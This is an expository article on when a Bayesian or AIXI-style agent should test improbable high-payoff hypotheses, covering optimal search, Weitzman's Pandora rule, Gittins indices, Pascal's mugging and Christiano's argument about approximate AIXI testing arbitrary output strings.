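# Exploration driven by improbable hypotheses that promise large payoffs for specific action sequences

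## What does it mean for an agent to test an improbable hypothesis?

In standard decision theory, an agent weighs each possible payoff by its probability, so it can have reason to act on an idea it thinks is almost certainly false if the payoff would be large enough were the idea true. This matters most for agents that learn by trial, because a payoff may depend on one exact sequence of actions among millions, and performing that sequence may be the only way to find out whether it brings the payoff. A long-shot hypothesis is an improbable hypothesis that a particular action sequence brings a large payoff. Philosophers, theorists of ideal agents and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI concerned with learning from rewards) have all asked when an agent should spend effort on such hypotheses.

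An agent uses a machine with a lever and two keys, marked 0 and 1. Each pull of the lever gives half a unit of reward, and pressing a key gives none. The agent has pulled the lever for a long time with steady results, but it has not ruled out that one particular string of 20 key presses, say 01101000111010010110, would permanently double the lever's reward. Nothing in its experience favours this string over the other 1,048,575 strings of the same length. Entering it would take 20 steps, so the agent would forgo ten units of reward. If the string worked, the agent would gain an extra 500,000 units over the next million steps. We will call this the lock example, after a combination lock.

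The agent chooses actions, and the environment, here the machine, responds to them. The reward is the number the agent receives at each step, here half a unit for a pull. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far, such as "enter the string once, then pull the lever forever". The prior is the set of probabilities the agent gives its hypotheses before it sees evidence, for instance one in a million for each string. The posterior is the set of probabilities after it sees evidence. If the agent enters the string and the lever still pays half a unit, the probability of that hypothesis falls to zero and the probabilities of the others rise to make up the difference. Expected value is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of 500,000 units has an expected value of half a unit.

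Most agents in this literature also discount, or count later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 now. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, also interprets this discount factor as a one per cent chance that the interaction ends at each step, so that it would last about 100 steps on average. In general, the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, H, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. Doubling the lever's reward is worth at most 50 units when H is 100, but about 500,000 when H is one million.

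Pulling the lever is exploitation, which means doing what the agent already knows gives reward. Pressing keys is exploration, which gives up some reward now for knowledge that may increase it later. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this trade-off with an online shop. The shop can show each customer the suggestion that has earned the most so far, or show a less familiar one and learn how customers respond.

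A Bayes-optimal agent decides whether to test an improbable hypothesis by comparing whole policies, including those that react to what a test reveals, and following the one with the highest expected total reward under its own prior. This calculation accounts for how the posterior will change after every future step, as *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) stresses. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that optimal exploration ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect future reward, so the agent at the machine has no reason to find out what the keys are made of.

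*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that resembles the lock. One of four places in a branching tree holds a reward of 1, and the agent assigns each the same probability. A policy that cannot react to what it finds collects 1/4 on average. A Bayes-optimal policy visits the places one at a time, ruling out each that has no reward, so it always ends up with the full reward. A wrong visit carries no penalty in that tree, whereas every wrong string in the lock example carries a penalty of ten units, so a Bayes-optimal agent may well not try any string.

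### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

The lock example does not explain where the agent's probability of one in a million comes from. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to assign such probabilities in 1964. Every hypothesis is expressed as a program, in a fixed programming language, that generates observations. The Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than a rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. Simple hypotheses therefore start with much more weight than complex ones, but every computable hypothesis starts with a weight above zero.

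The hypothesis "the keys do nothing" can be written as a short program. Adding "except that this string doubles the reward" makes the program longer because it has to specify the string. Specifying 20 arbitrary binary digits generally takes about 20 bits, though a string of 20 zeros would take fewer.

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) introduced AIXI, an agent built around this prior. AIXI starts with every program that could serve as its environment, taking actions as input and returning observations and rewards. It discards the programs that, given its past actions, would have produced different observations or rewards from those it received. Each remaining program has a weight that halves with every bit of the program's length. For every policy, AIXI calculates the weighted average of the total reward up to its horizon, then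 takes the first action of the best policy. After the environment responds, it repeats the calculation. The horizon is a separate choice, and Hutter uses chess to show why it matters. If the only reward comes at the end of a won game, an agent that maximizes only the reward from its next move would play very badly.

Rewards in the standard version of AIXI have a ceiling. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, keep every reward between 0 and 1 and require the discount weights to have a finite sum. With finitely many possible actions and observations, this guarantees that a best policy exists. It also means that the best possible outcome for AIXI is a reward of 1 at every remaining step. Without the ceiling, a payoff could grow faster than its probability shrinks, because a short program can specify an enormous number. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this difficulty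 in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend the agent to any continuous utility function over its history. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and "continuous" here means roughly that events in the very distant future make little difference to that number.

No computer can run AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that some algorithms approximate it and improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for modest gains. AIXI is still useful in theory because its behaviour follows from its definition, so an odd result cannot be due to a programmer's shortcut. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable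 environments, weighted by the prior, although another agent may do better in any particular environment.

### Two meanings of wasted effort

Suppose the agent enters its 20-key string, sees no change, and goes back to the lever with ten fewer units. An observer who calls the effort wasted could mean either of two things.

The observer might mean that the agent's own prior did not justify the test. Suppose the agent gives the string a one-in-a-million chance of paying off and has a horizon of a million steps, so that the expected gain is half a unit, while the attempt loses ten. An agent that tests the string anyway takes an expected loss under its own prior. It might do so because it sometimes acts at random, because its designers added a bonus for novelty, or because it miscalculated.

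Or the observer might know something that the agent does not. A technician who has opened the machine can see that no wire leads from the keys, and so knows that the agent used the ten units on something that could never have worked. The agent did not know this, and with a different prior or a longer horizon, the test could have been the right choice given the information it had.

*Reinforcement Learning* formalizes the same contrast with two standards for judging a learner. One is its expected return under its prior, and the other is regret, the gap between what the learner earns and what the best policy for the true environment would earn. Entering a useless string always adds to regret, since that policy would have kept pulling the lever. The test may still have raised the expected return under the prior.

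A Bayes-optimal agent cannot carry out a test that its own prior fails to justify. If its policy included such a test, another policy that was the same up to that point but skipped the test would have a higher expected total reward under the agent's own probabilities. This is impossible, because a Bayes-optimal policy maximizes that expected reward. The same argument applies at each later step, with the posterior in place of the prior. A better-informed observer could still find the agent's tests pointless.

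Repeated failure is weaker evidence against such an agent than it looks. A test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success fails 999 times in a thousand on average, even when the possible payoff is large enough to justify it. Someone who has watched a few hundred of these tests fail cannot yet tell whether the agent has an absurd prior or has been making reasonable bets.

The objection therefore has to be to one of the inputs to the calculation, which are the prior, the utility function and the horizon. In the lock example, changing any one of these can change whether the agent should try the string. If the horizon is 100 million steps instead of one million, the same one-in-a-million string is worth about 50 units, and trying it uses up only ten. If the horizon stays at one million steps but the string multiplies the reward by a thousand, it is worth about 500. If the probability falls to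 one in a billion and the string only doubles the reward, even the agent with the long horizon should stay at the lever. All these agents reason correctly from their inputs, so anyone who thinks one of them behaves absurdly has to say which input is wrong.

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of programming language, because it weights hypotheses by the length of their programs. In pure prediction this choice does little harm, since it changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter found no such limit on the harm for an agent that acts, so they call AIXI "a relative theory". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that, as a result, AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour with some universal priors.

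One can also object to multiplying value by probability at all, and so to Bayes-optimality as an ideal. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, makes roughly this objection and attributes the problem to the decision theory. However, its proposed axiom limits the product of probability and utility across all events. In practice, this restricts the prior and the utility function jointly, so the disagreement is still about those inputs.

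The full Bayesian calculation is feasible only for small or special problems. For a choice among n slot machines over h steps, *Reinforcement Learning* puts the number of belief states to evaluate on the order of h^(2n), which is 10^40 for ten machines and 100 steps. A shortcut exists for slot machines with discounted rewards, but it does not extend to more complex settings. Practical agents therefore rely on approximations and rules of thumb, which can lead them to run tests that even their own beliefs do not support.

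### Where long-shot hypotheses come from

Some long-shot hypotheses come from the agent's own prior, without anyone suggesting them. The Solomonoff prior contains a hypothesis for every string of keys because a program can express each one. *AIXI and Existential Despair*, another LessWrong post, describes an agent that suspects the bits 0011011000111010100 will bring it a large reward. The agent outputs them, notices nothing unusual, and moves on to the same kind of hypothesis about a different string. The post calls the example intentionally silly and says other hypotheses will probably complicate the real behaviour. The example still shows that the supply of such hypotheses is practically endless, and that a failed test of one string leaves the next almost as plausible as before.

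Other improbable hypotheses come from somebody's claim. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal how likely it is that he has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal answers one in ten quadrillion, and the mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day. Unlike a prior, a person who stands to gain can adjust the promised payoff to suit the agent's doubts. The claim is also evidence about both the speaker and the payoff. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that it is poor evidence, because it also raises the probability of rival stories, such as that the mugger is an evil tempter. On this view, an agent that would hand over the wallet has "already been mugged" by its own decision theory. The mugger's claim does seem to be poor evidence, but not every claim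 is. If a stranger points to one of a million otherwise equally likely strings on the lock, and has any chance of knowing the machine, that string deserves far more probability than the rest.

Errors in learned estimates are different, because the agent may hold no hypothesis about a special sequence. Many learners just store an estimate of the reward from each action. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues warn that a few data points can pull such estimates away from the truth, and they list protection against this as an advantage of having a prior. In their online shop, suppose the first customer to see an obscure product happens to fill a whole cart. The estimate for that suggestion is then far above its true average, so the shop will keep showing the product in pursuit of sales that were never likely. More trials tend to lower the estimate, provided the shop keeps learning from them. Until then,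 the shop is pursuing a payoff that a correct reading of its records would not support, which a Bayes-optimal agent would never do.

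## When is an improbable payoff worth testing for?

In the lock example, a test is worth its cost when the probability of the string exceeds roughly n/H, the number of steps the test takes divided by the effective horizon. This follows from comparing two policies. An agent that only pulls the lever collects half a unit per step, which comes to 0.5H after discounting. An agent that first enters a string of n keys collects nothing for n steps, and the delay multiplies the value of everything afterwards by γ^n. With probability p the string works, the lever pays 1 per step from then on, and the remaining rewards are worth H. Otherwise they are worth 0.5H, as before. The test therefore pays when

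γ^n × [pH + (1 − p) × 0.5H] > 0.5H,

which simplifies to p > γ^(−n) − 1. When H is much larger than n, the right-hand side is almost exactly n/H.

With 20 keys, an agent with a horizon of H = 1,000 should try them only if its chance of success is at least 0.02, or one in 50. At H = 1,000,000, the threshold falls to 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

The threshold also depends on how well the agent is already doing. If the lever normally yields r per step and can never yield more than 1, the threshold becomes (n/H) × r/(1 − r). At r = 0.9 it is nine times higher than in the lock example, because a working string would add little and each attempt gives up a lot of reward. At r = 0.01 it is 99 times lower, so an agent that earns almost nothing can reasonably try strings that it considers very unlikely to work. This all depends on the cap of 1. Without a cap, a large enough promised payoff could justify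 testing a string with any probability above zero.

### Why failure can justify another test

Now suppose no string stands out. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to "no string works" and divides the other 0.5 evenly among all 2^20 strings, so each has a probability of about one in 2.1 million. Setting this equal to 20/H gives a horizon of about 42 million steps. With a shorter horizon, the first test is not worth running.

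Each failed test raises the posterior probability of every remaining string. After k failures it is 1/(2,097,152 − k), which is one in 1.6 million halfway through the strings and about one in a million for the last one. Meanwhile, the probability that any string works falls from 1/2 to 1/3 at the halfway point, and to about one in a million before the last test. The agent therefore becomes more willing to try the next string even as it becomes more confident that the keys do nothing, because fewer and fewer strings share the remaining probability.

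Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, analysed a general version of this problem. An object is hidden in one of several boxes. Each search of a box has a cost, may miss the object even if it is there, and earns a reward if it succeeds. A failed search lowers the probability of the searched box and raises the others proportionally, as in the lock example. Ross proved that if the expected reward from searching some box exceeds the cost of searching it, no optimal strategy stops at that point.

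Under constant discounting, the agent's horizon always stretches equally far ahead, so the threshold stays at 20/H however long the agent has been searching. An agent for which the first test pays will therefore find that every later test pays too. It stops only when a string works or when it has tried them all, which takes about 21 million steps and gives up about 10.5 million units of undiscounted reward. By its own prior, the chance that no string works, and so that it will go through the whole list, is one half. (This assumes that the machine starts reading afresh at each attempt. If it responded to any 20 consecutive presses, the strings could overlap and would all fit into about a million presses.)

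A deadline does not necessarily stop the agent from trying every string. Suppose the agent does not discount but will stop operating after a fixed number of steps. Each failed test uses 20 of those steps, but it also makes the next string slightly more probable, which reduces the number of remaining steps needed to justify the next test by 20. The two effects cancel exactly, so an agent with a lifetime of more than about 42 million steps will also try every string. This result depends on the prior being spread evenly. An agent that assigned much more probability to a few strings than to the rest would try those few and then go back to the lever.

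The figure of 42 million steps comes from considering the first test in isolation, and a discounting agent can have reason to start sooner. One of Ross's examples shows why. An object is in the first box with probability 0.4 and in the second with probability 0.6. Each search costs 50, and finding the object earns 100. If the object is in the box searched, the search always finds it in the first box but only 65 per cent of the time in the second. On average, a single search loses at least 10, the best plan with two searches loses 1, and a plan with up to three gains about 2. Searching the first box loses on average when considered alone, but if it fails, the object must be in the second box, where each further search has an expected reward of 65 for a cost of 50.

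The same reasoning applies to the lock, where planning the whole series of tests in advance makes starting worthwhile at a horizon of about 33 million steps instead of 42 million. At a horizon of 35 million, roughly the first 350,000 tests each lose reward on average, but they raise the expected reward of later tests enough to make up for the loss. A Bayes-optimal agent takes this into account because it compares whole policies.

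This example puts half of the prior on a possibility that no test can confirm. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* models such cases as a search for an object that may be in an "unsearchable" location. It shows that the searcher can decide when to stop by looking ahead as many searches as there are locations, if the penalty for giving up meets a certain condition. For the lock, that would mean looking about a million tests ahead.

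### How much testing can a prior justify?

The probabilities of rival hypotheses sum to at most 1, so at most H/n strings can each have a probability of n/H or more. With n = 20, that is 50 strings at H = 1,000 and 50,000 at H = 1,000,000. Each test takes n steps, so testing all of them takes at most about H steps.

This rough calculation ignores renormalisation, the scaling up of the remaining probabilities after each failure, which can lift strings that started below the threshold over it. A more careful limit depends on q, the prior probability that no string works. Each worthwhile test has at least an n/H chance of success when it is run, so it multiplies the probability of having seen only failures by at most 1 − n/H. That probability can never fall below q, so the agent can run at most about (H/n) × ln(1/q) worthwhile tests, which take H × ln(1/q) steps. This limit is 0.69H steps if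 q is 0.5 and almost 14H if q is one in a million.

Neither limit is very reassuring. A discounting agent that tests for H steps without success loses about 63 per cent of the value it could have got from the lever.

### Weitzman's rule for choosing what to test first

All strings in the lock example promise the same payoff and take the same time to enter, so the agent should start with the most probable. The best order is less obvious when options differ in payoff and in the time or money needed to test them. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a version of this problem in which a searcher called Pandora faces a set of closed boxes. She knows the cost of opening each box and the probabilities of the prizes it may contain. She can open boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she has found.

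Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation price, z. This is the size of a prize already in hand that would make Pandora indifferent between stopping and opening that one box. Consider a box that costs c to open and contains a prize V with probability p and nothing otherwise. If she already has a prize worth z, opening the box gains her V − z with probability p. She is indifferent when p(V − z) = c, so

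z = V − c/p.

Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once her best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining box.

Suppose one box contains a sure 10 and costs 1 to open, while another has a 1 per cent chance of containing 1,000 and costs 5. The safe box has an expected net value of 9 and a reservation price of 10 − 1 = 9. The long shot has an expected net value of only 5, but its reservation price is 1,000 − 5/0.01 = 500, so Pandora should open it first.

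She should open the long shot first because the safe box will still be there if the long shot fails. A prize of 10 would not stop her from trying for 1,000, so she will open the long shot whichever box she starts with. Opening it first gives her a 1 per cent chance of winning the large prize without paying to open the safe box. The advantage is small here, with an expected net payoff of 13.91 if she opens the long shot first and 13.90 if she opens the safe box first. If she could open only one box, she should choose the safe one.

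In Weitzman's example, a firm wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either or both of two technologies. The first costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and would save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods, and would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, developing only the first is worth 55.5 and developing only the second is worth 19.7. Even so, the best plan starts with the second and is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for the best plan that starts with the first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) works through the same example without interest or delays. The reservation prices are then 70 for the first technology and 140 for the second, and the best plan is worth 78, against 75 for starting with the first.

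The reservation price does not depend on how bad the poor outcomes are, as long as they stay below z. A box that usually contains nothing can therefore rank above one that usually contains something modest. Weitzman concludes that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation". The formula does not favour improbable hypotheses as such, because when every box offers the same prize, the box with the highest probability of success per unit of cost ranks first.

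Weitzman's general formula also allows for delay, so it can express the lock threshold in another way. Entering a string takes only time, and its reservation price, as a reward per step, is about p/(p + n/H). This equals the lever's reward of 0.5 per step exactly when p = n/H. A one-in-a-million string at a horizon of a million steps has a reservation price of about 0.048 per step, so the agent should enter it only if the lever's reward is lower than that.

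This conversion works for one string at a time. The rule requires the contents of different boxes to be independent, and the strings are not, because at most one of them works. Weitzman warned that the best strategy could become very complicated in such cases, because opening one box also changes what the searcher believes about the others. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when prizes can be correlated in any way and the searcher knows them only from samples, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the value obtained by the best inspection order chosen in advance. Most of this difficulty doesn't arise for the lock, because its strings are interchangeable.

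### The Gittins index and the value of information

The reservation price is a special case of the Gittins index, which John Gittins developed for a broader class of problems. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the index by comparing each uncertain option with a fixed reward that the agent could stop and take instead. An option's index is the fixed reward at which continuing and stopping are equally good. Under the right conditions, always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal.

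These conditions cover the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Suppose a machine has a 1 per cent chance of being one that always pays 1 and a 99 per cent chance of being one that never pays. A single pull shows which it is. With a discount factor of 0.99, its Gittins index is about 0.50 per pull, so the agent should try it even if another machine reliably pays 0.49. With a discount factor of 0.9, the index falls to about 0.09.

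The expected reward from the next pull is only 0.01 in both cases. The rest of the index comes from the chance to keep pulling if the machine turns out to be good. In *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, Gittins and Wang (1992) call this remainder the learning component.

The learning component is closely related to the value of information, which is the expected gain from the better later choices that a test makes possible. For a string in the lock example, the value of information is about p × 0.5H, and testing the string loses about 0.5n. The two are equal at the threshold p = n/H.

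*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) uses the value of information to guide a reinforcement learner. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, from which it derives a distribution over each action's long-run value. It then estimates how much it would gain by learning an action's true value. This information is useful only if it changes the agent's choice, either because an action that looked inferior turns out to be the best or because the apparent best turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The agent averages these gains over its beliefs, adds the result to the action's expected value, and takes the action with the highest total. The added amount approaches zero as the agent's uncertainty about the values shrinks.

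Dearden and colleagues describe this as an approximation that considers one action at a time. The approximation can overrate an action, since a single trial rarely reveals the action's exact value. Judging tests one at a time can also put them in the wrong order. In an example by Scully and Terenin, the agent already has a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first has an even chance of containing 14, and the second has a one-in-five chance of containing 18. If the agent could open only one more box, the first would add 1 on average and the second 0.6. But because it can open both, it does better to start with the second, which gives an average net payoff of 11.4 instead of 11.3. The Gittins indices give the correct order, with 12 for the first box and 13 for the second. Scully and Terenin note that in other cases the loss from looking only one test ahead can be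 arbitrarily large.

The index is optimal when the options are independent and each stays unchanged while the agent works on another. Most environments do not meet these conditions, because one action often changes the effects of others. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, propose approximating such environments locally with slot-machine problems.

### An experiment in which exploration never ends

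In the examples so far, the agent knows how much reward it gives up by exploring. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that has to rely on a prior for this as well. Their Tiger-Treasure environment has two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. Before opening a door, the agent can listen for the tiger as often as it likes. Each time, it hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability above one half, and the true penalty for listening is 1.

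The agent learns from an expert who already knows where the gold is and so never listens. An agent that copied the expert without this knowledge would open a door at random, for an average return of about −45. If listening were perfectly reliable, listening once and then opening the right door would return about 9. The demonstrations contain no information about the penalty for listening, and the agent never observes any rewards itself. Vuorio and colleagues therefore gave it a prior over the reward for listening, expressed as a fraction of the highest possible reward, and varied the prior's mean, k*.

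As k* rose towards 1, the agent listened for longer and found the gold more often. When k* reached 1, it never exploited what it had learned, and in some runs it listened endlessly. Vuorio and colleagues found that the behaviour matched the Bayes-optimal policy for each prior. They also tested the method in a larger maze that the agent saw as an image. There, a middle range of k* produced about as much exploration as a hand-designed reward, while other values produced too much or too little.

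Given its prior, the agent is right to listen endlessly. At k* = 1, it expects listening to be as rewarding as the best thing it has learned about, so it has no reason to stop. This prior was far off, because the true reward for listening is −1, which is a fraction of −0.1.

The experiment is only partly comparable to the lock example. Its agent overestimated the reward for the act of exploring itself, rather than a distant payoff that exploration might uncover. It also could not correct its mistake, because it received no evidence about rewards. If it had observed the penalty for each act of listening, it could have revised its estimate. An agent at the machine sees the lever's payment after every attempt and will eventually run out of strings to try.

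### When long shots deserve the effort

Scientific and industrial research often resembles Pandora's problem, because existing methods usually remain available after a failed experiment, and a successful one can bring benefits for years. Suppose a laboratory has 100 independent projects like the long shot above, each with a cost of 5 and a 1 per cent chance of a result worth 1,000. If it runs them one after another until one succeeds, the probability of at least one success is 63 per cent, and the expected gain after costs is about 317, compared with 5 for a single project.

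Cheap preliminary tests make long shots even more attractive. Scully and Terenin show that the Gittins index remains optimal when the agent can inspect a box in two stages, first paying for partial information and then deciding whether to pay for the rest. Suppose the laboratory can spend 1 on a pilot study of each project, and the pilots identify one project in ten as promising without rejecting any that would succeed. Completing a promising project costs another 4, and one in ten of these projects succeeds. The overall chance of success is still 1 per cent, and a completed project still costs 5, but the reservation price rises from 500 to 860 because the laboratory abandons most failures early.

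The case for starting with long shots weakens when the searcher can run only a few tests. Weitzman points out that his rule does not give the right order if Pandora can open only some of the boxes, and that a binding time limit shifts the best policy towards less risky options. Risk aversion does the same. The choice also changes if a safe option disappears while the searcher pursues something else. If the sure 10 in the earlier example were available only at the start, Pandora should take it instead of trying for the 1,000.

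Tests that can do lasting damage need a much higher probability of success to be worth running. Weitzman notes that a box's discount can also represent the chance that opening it causes an accident that ends the search and destroys all rewards. In the lock example, this chance adds to the threshold, the probability of success a string needs to be worth trying. With a horizon of a million steps, the threshold is normally 0.00002. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently breaking the machine, the threshold would be about 0.001, roughly fifty times as high.

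## Would an agent with a universal prior try arbitrary action sequences?

For AIXI in its standard form, the Solomonoff prior usually makes a string too improbable to be worth testing on the lock. Suppose adding an exception for a working string to the program "the keys do nothing" makes the program b bits longer. The string then has a probability of roughly 2^(−b), which exceeds the threshold of n/H only if b is smaller than log₂(H/n). With 20 keys and a horizon of a million steps, the limit is 15.6 bits. The digits of an arbitrary string alone take more bits than that, so the agent should not test such strings. It might still try 20 zeros, if the whole exception fits into 15 bits. An exception of 40 bits would be worth testing only at a horizon of about 22 trillion steps.

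Paul Christiano came to a very different conclusion in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the 2011 post whose agent tests one arbitrary string after another. He predicted that an approximate AIXI running on a physical computer would come to doubt that its actions have any effect and then behave erratically. His argument requires only that the agent believe it loses nothing by trying these strings, so its prior does not have to favour them.

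### Christiano's three models

Christiano's agent sits in an indestructible box with two wires, W1 for its incoming observations and rewards and W2 for its outputs. The universe outside follows simple laws, which the agent can infer. A program that describes that universe needs another 10,000 bits to specify which signals in it are the ones on W1 and W2. Christiano first supposes that the agent can do perfect Solomonoff induction and considers two natural candidates for the program it would settle on.

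In Model 1, the agent's outputs set the voltage on W2, everything else follows the laws of physics, and the agent receives whatever arrives on W1.

In Model 2, the program ignores the agent's outputs. Everything follows the laws of physics, including the computer that runs the agent, and the agent again receives whatever arrives on W1.

Both models predict the agent's past inputs perfectly. The simulated computer in Model 2 calculates the same outputs that the agent produced, so the same voltages appear on W2. The models differ only in what they predict would have happened if the agent had produced something else, which the agent never observes. Model 2 is shorter because it does not have to specify where W2 is or how to override its voltage. Christiano puts the difference at around 10,000 bits, which makes Model 2 more probable by a factor of about 2^10,000.

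An agent that believed only Model 2 would have no reason to prefer one action to another. In a mixture of models, Model 2 drops out of the decision altogether. The expected reward of a policy π is

w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃(π) + …,

where each w is a model's weight and each V is the reward that the model predicts. V₂ is the same for every policy, so it raises all the totals equally, however large w₂ is. The choice depends on the remaining models, in which outputs make some difference.

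Christiano's example of these is Model 3. It is the same as Model 2, except that if the agent ever outputs 0011011000111010100, a large reward signal arrives on the next step. Suppose this exception takes 100 bits to describe. Model 3 is then far less probable than Model 2, but Model 2 doesn't affect the agent's decision. Model 3 is 2^9,900 times more probable than Model 1, the only one of the three in which the agent controls its wire in the normal way.

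The threshold of n/H does not protect this agent. At the lock, an agent has to give up pulls of the lever to enter a string. Christiano's agent expects to give up nothing by outputting 19 particular bits, because it is almost certain that its reward will be the same whatever it outputs. It would lose something only if Model 1 were true, and it gives Model 1 almost no weight compared with Model 3.

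When the agent outputs the string and no reward comes, it discards Model 3. Models 1 and 2 both predicted this, so their relative weights stay the same. The agent then moves on to Model 4, which has the same form but a different string. If the exception takes 81 bits plus one for each digit to specify, every such model with a string of up to about 9,900 digits has more weight than Model 1. There are more than 10^60 strings of 200 digits alone, so the agent would never finish testing them. The earlier limit on the number of worthwhile tests does not apply, because it assumed that each test gives up some reward and must have a high enough chance of success to make up for the loss.

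A real machine could not do perfect induction, and Christiano describes how this limitation might protect it. Since the machine cannot simulate itself, it cannot check that Model 2 reproduces all of its outputs. If it treats each unchecked output bit as a coin toss, Model 2 loses one bit of support per toss, and Model 1 catches up after about 10,000 tosses. Christiano doubts that this would last, because a sensible method of inference would give some fixed probability to the idea that physics explains all the outputs, instead of penalising that idea again at every step. The machine might also observe its own hardware, or start with the information that an algorithm produces its outputs. He considers it fragile to rely on good behaviour that depends on an AI failing to realise something true.

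### Does AIXI have to explain its own actions?

In January 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, raised two objections to this argument. A comment under Christiano's post makes much the same points.

One objection is that the programs in AIXI's prior read the agent's actions from a separate input channel. Wyeth (2025) explains in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that no program therefore needs any bits to specify where the actions come from. If the agent watches a robot arm move as instructed, "the arm copies the action channel" is a shorter explanation than a simulation of the computer that chose the movement.

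This achieves less than it seems to against the argument as Christiano stated it. His Model 1 already reads the outputs from a free channel. Its extra 10,000 bits specify where in the physical universe those outputs take effect, and a free channel does not supply that information. Commenters questioned the size of the gap for a different reason, since a program that has located W1 may need far fewer bits to find W2. One of them accepted this but thought the gap would still be large enough. That seems right, because if the exception takes 100 bits to specify, a gap of 500 bits would serve Christiano's purpose as well as one of 10,000.

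The objection is much stronger for an agent that doesn't need a physical model of the world. At the lock, a short program that reads each action and gives half a unit of reward for a pull accounts for everything the agent has seen. A program that ignored the actions would have to contain the agent's whole decision procedure to predict when the lever gives a reward. The counterpart of Model 1 is therefore the simpler program here, so testing sacrifices the usual amount of reward and the limit of log₂(H/n) bits applies. We would then expect the behaviour that Genewein and colleagues describe, in which AIXI explores only where it expects exploration to be useful and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

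The objection is also strong for the uncomputable AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. No program in its prior can contain a working copy of it, so Model 2 has no general way to reproduce its outputs. Christiano's argument is best read as a claim about computable approximations that have learned enough physics to predict their own hardware.

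### Do the strange hypotheses cancel out?

Wyeth's other objection is that hypotheses like Model 3 would probably cancel out of the agent's calculation. A commenter on the post suggested that this might happen because, for every model in which outputting some string adds an amount a to the agent's utility, there is another in which the same string subtracts a. The two programs should be about equally long, and an agent that has never output the string has no evidence to tell them apart. Christiano had already considered general cancellation and thought it extremely unlikely.

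Neither side worked through a case, but the lock example is simple enough to work through here. Suppose s is a string of 20 keys, the horizon is a million steps, and there is no discounting. Suppose also that "s is good" and "s is bad" each have probability p. Entering s still means giving up ten units from the lever.

Suppose the payoff can come only once and is either +30 or −30. The two possibilities average to zero, so the agent would give up ten units for no expected gain. It should not enter s, whatever the value of p, even if the payoff were a thousand times larger.

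The result changes if the payoff comes every time the agent enters s. The payoff from the first entry still averages zero, but an agent that receives +30 can keep entering the string, and one that receives −30 can go back to the lever. Each entry of a good string yields 30 units instead of the ten the lever would have yielded, and the agent can enter it 50,000 times in a million steps. Compared with using the lever, the agent gains about a million units if the good hypothesis is true and loses 40 if the bad one is. Testing the string is worthwhile once p exceeds about one in 100,000, practically the same threshold as if the bad hypothesis did not exist.

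The expected gains and losses from permanent changes again cancel. If s is as likely to permanently double the lever's reward as to permanently disable the lever, the possible gain and loss are each 500,000 units. Trying s reveals which hypothesis was true, but the agent can't use that knowledge. The gains and losses cancel only if the agent can't escape the loss. If a second lever always gives a reward of 0.4, an agent that has broken the first one can switch, so it loses only 100,000 units. The test is then worthwhile when p exceeds one in 40,000, compared with one in 50,000 if s could do no harm.

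Cancellation depends on whether the agent can act on what it learns from the test. Model 3 is most naturally read as predicting a reward each time the agent outputs the string, so its negative twin does not cancel it, and Christiano's conclusion holds despite this objection. With rewards capped at 1 per step, a bonus on one step in every 20 could never make up for 20 missed pulls, so the repeatable payoff at the lock has to exceed the cap. But even a small bonus within the cap would be enough for Christiano's agent, because it thinks it is giving up nothing.

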